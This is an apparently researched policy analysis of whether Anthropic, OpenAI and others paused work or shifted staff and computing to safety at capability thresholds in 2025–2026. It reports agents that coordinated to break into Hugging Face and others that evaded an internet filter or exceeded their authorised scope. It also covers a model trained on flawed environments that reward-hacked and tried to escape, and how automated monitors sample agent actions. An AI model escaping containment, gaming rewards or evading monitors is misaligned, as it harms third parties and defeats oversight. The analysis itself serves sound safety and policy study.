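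How early or late the safeguards were depends on which model first reached the threshold. Anthropic's were about three months late if that model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on time if it was Opus 4, and early if even Opus 4 was below the threshold. OpenAI's timing is uncertain for the same reason, since its first model to reach the threshold could have been o3, ChatGPT agent or a later one.

Independent testers could narrow this down by running the same uplift trial on the older and newer models, without safeguards and with equal effort to draw out their abilities. If o3 helped novices as much as ChatGPT agent did, the date of OpenAI's declaration would look more like a choice. If ChatGPT agent helped clearly more, the result would support the company's account. The trial would have to be large enough to detect a modest benefit, and the developers would have to provide unrestricted versions of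 models they no longer sell.

It would also help to see a company reverse a precaution. If Anthropic had finished testing Opus 4, found it below the threshold and published the evidence, it would have shown that the threshold could be measured and that the company had protected the model before it had to. The most revealing case would be a company declaring that a model had crossed a threshold while its safeguards were unfinished, then holding the model back. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have been such a case if tests had put it above the threshold. Astra, which OpenAI announced as possibly "Critical" before releasing it, is closer to one.

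To tell how early the work began, outsiders would need to know when each project started and how many people worked on it before and after the first warning. Internal records could show this, but the public dates cover only the last part of the work.

| Model and field | First public warning | Declaration | Release | Warning to release | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biological and similar weapons | February 2025, "substantial probability" for the next model | 22 May 2025, precautionary | 22 May 2025 | About 3 months | Classifiers, vetted exemptions, more than 100 security controls |
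| ChatGPT agent, biology and chemistry | February 2025, deep research "on the cusp" | 17 July 2025, precautionary | 17 July 2025 | About 5 months | Refusal training, two-layer monitoring, account bans |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | December 2025, next models might reach "High" | 5 February 2026, precautionary | 5 February 2026 | About 2 months | Monitoring, restricted access for sensitive work |
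| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cybersecurity | Spring 2025, early warning threshold passed | None for this preview | March 2025 (preview) | None: Google reported the alert on a model it was releasing | Faster work on mitigations, response plan in preparation |

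## Whether developers slow down at a threshold

When Anthropic and OpenAI declared threshold crossings in 2025 and early 2026, they released each model the same day with its safeguards running, so there was little for the threshold to delay. Later in 2026, developers began to stop training runs and withhold finished models. These slowdowns could show that thresholds affect the speed of development as well as the timing of safeguards, but in most cases the developers gave another reason.

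The year's first long delay was to a model's release. In April, Anthropic called its model Mythos too dangerous for the public, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches. Amodei later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That would be a large loss, but it is his own estimate, made months afterwards. A company that withholds a model can also keep training the next one and use the withheld one for its own research.

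### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's slowdown began with an accident in July. The company was testing agents (models that use tools and act with little supervision) on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The accident was a containment failure involving models that OpenAI was already using.

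OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that immediately after the break-in, the company paused inference (running a trained model) on its research computers wherever a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards, and OpenAI did not report stopping pre-training.

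OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. The dates suggest that the break-in caused the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote about that pause in the past tense on 18 August, so the pause probably started by 4 August. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. Earlier test results may have worried its staff, but the formal finding apparently came too late to have started the pause.

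The hold on the largest run probably had both causes. OpenAI intended the run for future versions of Astra and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs and gave no date for restarting them.

### What the threshold added

The threshold's effect is clearest in OpenAI's monitoring rules. The company's new system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. After the finding about Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also required its strictest security for work on Astra and for all work on hacking, and paused any Astra work that did not yet meet the new standard. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems,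 with priority given to safety and alignment work.

The monitoring can also stop individual runs. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems for investigation. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI puts the overhead at about 20 per cent of the inference it monitors, not of all its computing. This overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does, unlike that of a two-week pause.

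Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development. It added that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk. OpenAI had promised safeguards during development for "Critical" models long before Astra existed, and it applied that promise before it was sure of the result. This is good evidence that a threshold can slow development.

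The break-in probably still affected what OpenAI did in August. Two of the controls it introduced for Astra, isolated test environments and limits on network access, address the kind of failure that had let the agents reach Hugging Face. Without that failure, OpenAI might have chosen weaker controls. Astra had no part in the break-in, so the threshold finding was separate evidence of danger, but OpenAI considered that evidence while still repairing the earlier damage.

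### From a possible crossing to release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the "Critical" level. Unlike the crossings of 2025 and early 2026, this one was not declared as a precaution. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

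Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than Sol on this version, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so the decision still involved judgement.

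In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Agence France-Presse reported that the rollout began two days later, with more limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's approval came only 25 days after the first warning. Because OpenAI announced the confirmed crossing and its approval together, the confirmation added no publicly visible delay.

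OpenAI could move this fast partly because it had started earlier. It says it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and it credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In tests modelled on the July break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself and also decided what counted as enough. It had not published a release date for Astra before August, so outsiders can't tell how long the model was delayed.

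### Pauses after other incidents

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations that summer and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month before the post, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. Those breaches probably led Anthropic to stop the work.

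The pause evidently left much of Anthropic's training running. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR later learned of three internal models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic may have paused the riskiest environments and finished these models with the others.

In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause than the one in August. Press Trust of India quoted the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" also applies to training. Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had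 probed American government websites during the summer. Both accounts describe an incident, and neither mentions a capability threshold. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, but set no date.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for staying within its scope. A capability threshold would not catch this problem, because the successor could be no more capable than the original and still exceed its scope more often. The September report gave no new release date.

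Meta also delayed a model. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had cited a delay to its Muse model over safety and security concerns while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. One reason was how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he set out what Anthropic would do on its own. He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

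Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He presented the delay as a precaution, but METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

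Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the resulting "costly delays", but notes that the company had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models. Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause, in which Anthropic holds back some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. Such a hold can protect the public from misuse without slowing research. It also lengthens the time between building a model and showing it to competitors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that longer delay makes it harder for developers to trust that a rival is pacing.

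Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same.

The effect of a wait depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose Anthropic finishes one every six weeks, which is close to the spacing of the three internal models, and each speeds up research by 10 per cent over the previous one. With a 14-day wait, researchers would spend a third of each cycle using the previous model, which would make research about 3 per cent slower on average. A 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei recommends for a law, would make it about 13 per cent slower because researchers would always be one or two models behind. Both slowdowns would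 be larger if each new model brought a bigger improvement.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The training delay and the hold on releases were already under way when he announced them, but the 14-day wait had not yet started.

| Developer and what it stopped | How long | Main cause | Had it ended? |
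|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | Precaution | Yes |
| OpenAI: research runs with code or internet tools | From July | Incident | Partly, by 18 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Incident | Yes, apparently by 18 August |
| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Incident and threshold | Yes |
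| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August | Threshold, at first as a precaution | Mostly, though OpenAI still held some smaller runs on 1 September |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer | Probably incident | Apparently, for the training environments |
| OpenAI: work with its most capable models | From late September | Incident | No end date announced with the pause |
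| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From its planned date in October | Poor results in safety tests | No new date reported in September |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | November to January, or longer | Precaution | No, as of 30 November |
| Anthropic: general release of new advanced models | Until safeguards improve | Precaution | No, as of 30 November |
| Anthropic: use of new models to build successors | 14 days for each model | Precaution | Not yet introduced on 30 November |

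Only the restrictions on Astra clearly began with a finding about a capability threshold. Incidents stopped a wider range of work, and stopped it faster, probably because they showed that a particular system had failed. A threshold finding is a judgement about harm that a model might do, and a developer that has prepared well for it should have to stop very little work. A short delay at a threshold could therefore mean either that the developer had prepared well or that its standard for release was low.

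### Anthropic's measured progress

METR measured faster progress at Anthropic while the company was slowing parts of its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to the company's models.

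The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

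The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR concluded that progress had accelerated to around twice the earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

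In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic reported in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. These internal models rule out the interpretation that progress was steady except for a single jump with Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest that interpretation. Anyone who judged Anthropic's pace by its releases would have underestimated it.

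Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that might help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check but thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap". His reason is plausible, but the redactions would also protect the company from criticism. METR's access makes its estimate more credible than a company's own, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

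Anthropic's pauses may have slowed progress even if the estimate doesn't show it. The work behind the estimate ended in October, before the postponed pre-training run was due to start, so the estimate cannot measure that delay. A few weeks' pause in summer would also be hard to see in a year's trend. If all progress had stopped for four weeks, the year's rate without the stop would have been 1.9 × 52/48, or about 2.1 times the earlier rate, which is well inside METR's interval.

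A six-week delay is small compared with the acceleration. The table below assumes that Anthropic makes no progress for six weeks of the year and works at METR's estimated speed for the rest.

| Speed compared with the earlier rate | Average over a year with a six-week stop | Weeks of stopping needed to return to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 0.97 | 5 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.24 | 15 |
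| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.68 | 25 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 2.48 | 33 |

On the main estimate, Anthropic would have to stop for almost half the year to return to its earlier pace. The real delay has less effect than the table suggests, because a company that postpones pre-training can still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning. A six-week delay could cancel the acceleration only if the acceleration is close to METR's lowest figure.

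### Releases by competitors

Competitors kept releasing models during and just after the pauses. Hindustan Times reported that on 10 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model whose weights anyone can download. Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, just after the run restarted, according to iClarified. On 30 September, days after OpenAI announced its broader stop, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, though Business Today reported that Google restricted access at first.

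Anthropic and OpenAI also released models while urging or practising restraint. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. OpenAI began releasing Astra within a week of restarting its largest run.

These releases are weak evidence that anyone sped up to exploit a competitor's pause. Developers had probably trained most of the models before the pauses began, and a release shows little about the speed of current training. But the releases show that OpenAI stopped work in August without any sign that its competitors would stop too, which a strict version of the competition view would not predict. Tan's argument has a similar problem, because it implies that a limited disaster would not interrupt a race, yet the Hugging Face break-in interrupted OpenAI's training. The interruption was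 brief, however, and OpenAI resumed under tighter controls without waiting for other companies to slow down. The competition view may explain how long the pauses lasted better than why they happened.

### Whether the delays cost anything

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no amounts, but the changes it described likely had a real cost, because expensive computers cannot do their planned work while engineers rebuild the systems around them. OpenAI said that many workloads were still waiting weeks after the break-in.

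How much the delay sets Anthropic back is harder to judge. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay to all its work would use up almost half of it. But pre-training is only one stage of development, and the company may recover some of the time later. Diario TI reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and Scripps News reports that it is building new computing systems to better protect model weights. This suggests that the delay is giving staff time for security work.

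Some of the delay might have happened anyway. A training run cannot start until its chips, data, software and staff are all ready. Suppose security work makes a run six weeks late, but a shortage of chips would have made it four weeks late. The security work then accounts for only two of the six weeks. OpenAI might also have held its run for other reasons, because developers often learn from smaller runs before starting a large one. Neither company has published a schedule that would show how much of the delay safety work caused, and either could honestly describe the whole delay as time spent on safety.

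Tech Trenches suspects that the delay was for publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and only the company will decide when the work is good enough to begin. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced the delay in Amodei's essay eleven days later. Its share price then rose 15.9 per cent in a day, according to WPXI. The rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because a major index provider was adding the shares that day and funds that track its indexes had to buy them.

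The blog post also cites the best evidence against its suspicion. On 26 October, before the listing, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had decided to delay pre-training "for more than a month" to protect its weights, and listed the delay as a business risk. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company delayed something. Anthropic could still have chosen a favourable moment to publicise a real delay, and the delay could have been only a small sacrifice.

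Writers who want more caution disagree about how much credit Anthropic deserves. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says it doesn't always do so. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, so a six-week delay would be far too short even if every day of it were genuine.

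The dates are more consistent with real but modest slowdowns than with pure publicity. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI's August pause, because the company stopped several kinds of work soon after a failure that outsiders investigated. Anthropic's prospectus supports its delay, but nothing public shows what the schedule would have been without the security work. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. If they can see the original plan for the run, the date when the chips were ready and the list of unfinished security work, they could report in January how much of the wait was for safety.

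## Whether staff, computing power and testing time move to safety

A developer that postpones a training run frees people and computers, which it can then use for safety or for products. Outsiders can sometimes see that a run has stopped, but they rarely see where the resources went. They depend on figures that developers choose to publish, and those figures measure different things.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

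The best-known promise of safety resources was not tied to a capability threshold. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the work, that the team never got close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups.

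Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because the promise was for a fixed amount, 20 per cent of the 2023 total. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, which would have been about 7 per cent of the total in 2024 and 2 per cent in 2025. The promised amount may have been larger if "secured" included chips ordered but not yet received.

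OpenAI has since closed other teams. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness group, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had broken up its mission alignment team of six or seven people, a change the company described as routine reorganisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. That is one critic's estimate, and there is no reliable count of OpenAI's whole safety staff to compare it with.

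After a team is closed, the same people may continue its work elsewhere. But they lose a leader whose job is to argue for their share of computing power, and Leike's team had trouble getting its share even when it had such a leader.

OpenAI's first framework was already in force when the company closed its superalignment team. The framework's thresholds required tests and safeguards for particular models, but not the long-term research the team was doing. The closure therefore fits the worry that thresholds draw resources towards the safeguards they require.

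### Shares of computing power in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that AI developers regularly disclose how they divide their computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported the company's own split for the week of 13 to 20 July. About 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development that week went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That total excludes the computers that serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's computing was probably lower, unless the filters that screen customers' requests use enough computing power to make up the difference.

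Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers the estimate conservative. The company also says some safety research needs human expertise more than computing power, so safety work could have a low share of computing power but a higher share of staff.

News outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. Mint and Business Today report it as safety's share of the computing used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as AI-driven work's share of all research computing. The figure measures safety work only if Mint and Business Today are right, in which case safety has a larger share of the computing in AI-driven research than in Anthropic's research overall.

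A single week cannot show whether safety's share rises near a threshold. The July week was at least fairly ordinary, because it came after most of a large security effort had ended and before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Comparing safety's share before and after the company declares a threshold crossing would be far more informative than the 6 per cent figure alone.

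The percentage is also hard to convert into money. Anthropic gave no figure for safety research spending in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. As a rough estimate, safety computing cost about $270 million in those six months, assuming that half of the spending went to research and development and that the July share held throughout.

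Cash probably doesn't limit this spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calculates that the company had about $131 billion on hand in June. Chips and skilled researchers are scarcer, and Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for both. thezvi also thinks that in the filing the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would not be surprising in a document written for investors.

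OpenAI's figure for monitoring has yet another base, the inference computing that its new system covers. The company estimates that the system adds 20 per cent to that computing, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the increase varies between training and evaluation workloads. The system would add 5 per cent to OpenAI's total computing if the monitored inference were a quarter of that total, and 1 per cent if it were a twentieth. OpenAI has not said which share is closer.

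This 20 per cent, the 20 per cent of 2023 and Anthropic's 6 per cent therefore cannot be compared with one another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing power each of five large developers uses for research and for inference. These estimates could provide a common denominator, but only the developers know how much of that computing power goes to safety.

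Of these figures, the figure for monitoring has the clearest link to a threshold, because OpenAI extended the monitoring system to all of Astra's work with tools after finding that the model might be "Critical". The monitoring is also likely to continue for as long as the rule is in place.

### Engineers moved at Anthropic

Anthropic moved staff to security at least twice in 2026. The first move began in early April, but the company did not disclose it until 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

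The second move accompanied the delayed training run in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. More than 100 others, including senior team leaders, were to follow.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, so 100 people are about 2 per cent of the staff. There is no reliable total for April, but the prospectus can be used to make a rough estimate. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue per employee as $1.4 million in the year to September 2025. Based on the growth rates in the filing, revenue in that year was probably between $2.5 billion and $2.9 billion, so Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees.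 If its staff then grew at a steady rate, it had about 3,200 employees in early April, and the 150 engineers were nearly 5 per cent of them.

| Staff moved | New work | Share of all staff | Did they go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 product engineers, from April | Security, reliability and privacy | Nearly 5%, with 3% to 8% possible | Mostly, by early summer |
| Researchers from pre-training and reinforcement learning, from April | Safeguards and security | Number not published | Probably, by early summer |
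| Dozens of technical staff, by 30 November | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | About 1% if there were 50 | No return date reported |
| More than 100 others, after 30 November | The same | About 2% | No return date reported |

These are shares of all staff, including sales and legal. The shares of engineers and researchers must be higher, perhaps much higher, but Anthropic has not published how many it employs. The moves also don't show how many people were already working on safety.

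Anthropic said it began the April effort because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's own use of autonomous agents had outgrown the old controls, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. It did not attribute the effort to a capability threshold. The work started about three months before the July break-ins, so it was a response to rising capability and not to an accident. *If-then* planning might produce the same behaviour, but so might ordinary concern about being hacked.

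The same difficulty arises with hiring. Anthropic's recruitment post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* gives the arrival of a "riskier regime" as the reason both for activating ASL-3 and for recruiting more machine-learning specialists. On that account, more capable models led to both, and the threshold did not cause the hiring.

### A surge or a lasting change

The April effort was designed to be temporary. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers stayed for ten weeks, they put in about 29 person-years of work, as much as a permanent team of 29 does in a year. If the 100 people moved in November return after six weeks, they will contribute fewer than 12 person-years, compared with 100 for each year they stay.

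A short effort can still bring lasting protection. Anthropic's engineers set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and retired old infrastructure. The traffic block stays in place even if the engineers who set it up return to product work, though someone has to maintain it and judge requests for exceptions.

Other safety work is continuous, such as checking the "environments" used in reinforcement learning, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring has a flaw, a model can learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, because a person had to rule on each one that the automated checks flagged. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for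 about a month while staff rebuilt the system. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems and put them back only after repairs.

Safety work can fall behind even when its budget isn't cut, as the backlog shows. Suppose staff can check 100 environments a week, and researchers start producing 150 instead of 100. The backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 500 after ten weeks. A month-long freeze clears most of it, but it grows again afterwards unless the company checks faster or builds more slowly. Anthropic rebuilt its review process during the freeze and required every repaired environment to pass it, but later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving flawed environments in use.

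The April effort also left a gap. Anthropic wrote that it had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where its models took unauthorised actions on the real internet. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet, and in a separate test the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given one of them access. Keeping the 150 engineers on security for longer might not have prevented these incidents, since nobody had assigned them to the problem. A permanent team with a broader remit might have been more likely to notice it.

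*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the slowdowns at both companies but thought serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing". He wanted the companies to use the extra time to build these controls. By November, Anthropic had restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, so it had done at least some of this work.

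Moving staff from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safety adds to safety work and slows development, while hiring new people only adds to safety work. But development was only partly reduced during the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) cites a note in Amodei's essay where he acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued.

Counting staff may become less useful as AI does more of the work. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Amodei warned his staff that AI could soon automate most technical work and that the company might slow hiring to avoid layoffs. The company grew anyway, but by August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000, for a total of at least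 21,000 blocked decisions that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them.

With that arrangement, a company could greatly increase its oversight by adding computing power and hardly any staff. People could also end up reviewing a very small share of cases. Fifty cases out of 100,000 is one in 2,000, and the protection depends on the automated systems choosing the right 50.

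### Security work and safety work

Anthropic counts security as part of safety. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security first among four areas where the company must prepare for more capable models, ahead of safeguards, alignment and policy. Frameworks also require strong protection of model weights at some thresholds, so a definition of safety without security would omit one of the main requirements that thresholds trigger.

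But a company would spend heavily on security even if its models were harmless. A competitor could use stolen weights to copy its product, and Mathur reports that Anthropic also plans to use its secure clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. Customers also expect their data to be private and the service to be reliable. Keeping a service running does very little to reduce a model's risks, so the figure of 150 engineers overstates the move to safety by the number who worked on reliability, which Anthropic has not published.

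Work should count as safety work if it would stop a harm that the model could do or help someone else do, whatever the team is called. Limits on outgoing network traffic count because they make it harder for a thief to copy the model's weights and for an agent to connect to the internet. Most privacy work does not, although reducing access to customer data might also limit what a misbehaving agent could reach.

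Work on training environments similarly has both safety and commercial value, because models that do the task instead of gaming the score are better products. To test whether repairing flawed environments also reduces danger, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with known flaws. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader rewarded it. None of the company's public models that took the same cybersecurity tests misbehaved as much.

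The experiment is good evidence that carefully checking training environments counts as safety work. However, Anthropic ran it on its own models, and training only on flawed environments exposes a model to far more of them than the few that go undetected in practice.

The 18,000 security problems that Anthropic says it has found and fixed are harder to interpret. Amodei said the number was typical of what companies across the industry were finding with AI's help. Such a count depends on how closely a company looks and what it treats as a problem, and it mixes trivial faults with serious ones. If a model found most of them in automated scans, the total could be large with little human effort. It would be more useful to know how many could have let an outsider reach the model weights, and how long those had been open.

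### Time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months of testing. For o3, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient. METR, which also tested o3, described its testing time as relatively short.

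OpenAI's explanation is plausible for question sets, but less so for uplift trials and the search for universal jailbreaks, which take people's time. If an ability in GPT-4 took two months to find, automation would have to replace the insight of the people who found it.

Testing time does not appear to have returned to six months in later cases. FAR.AI worked on the safeguards of ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks in July 2025. OpenAI approved Astra's safeguards 25 days after first warning that the model might be "Critical", though some of the tests may have begun earlier. METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 took much more work, about 28 weeks full-time for one person, but it examined the company's speed of development rather than a model awaiting release.

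More frequent releases make testing times harder to compare, because a developer that tests six models for a month each spends as much time in total as one that tests a single model for six months. If each model is only a small improvement, later tests can build on earlier ones. Shorter tests are more dangerous when a model improves suddenly, because nobody has had long to study its new abilities.

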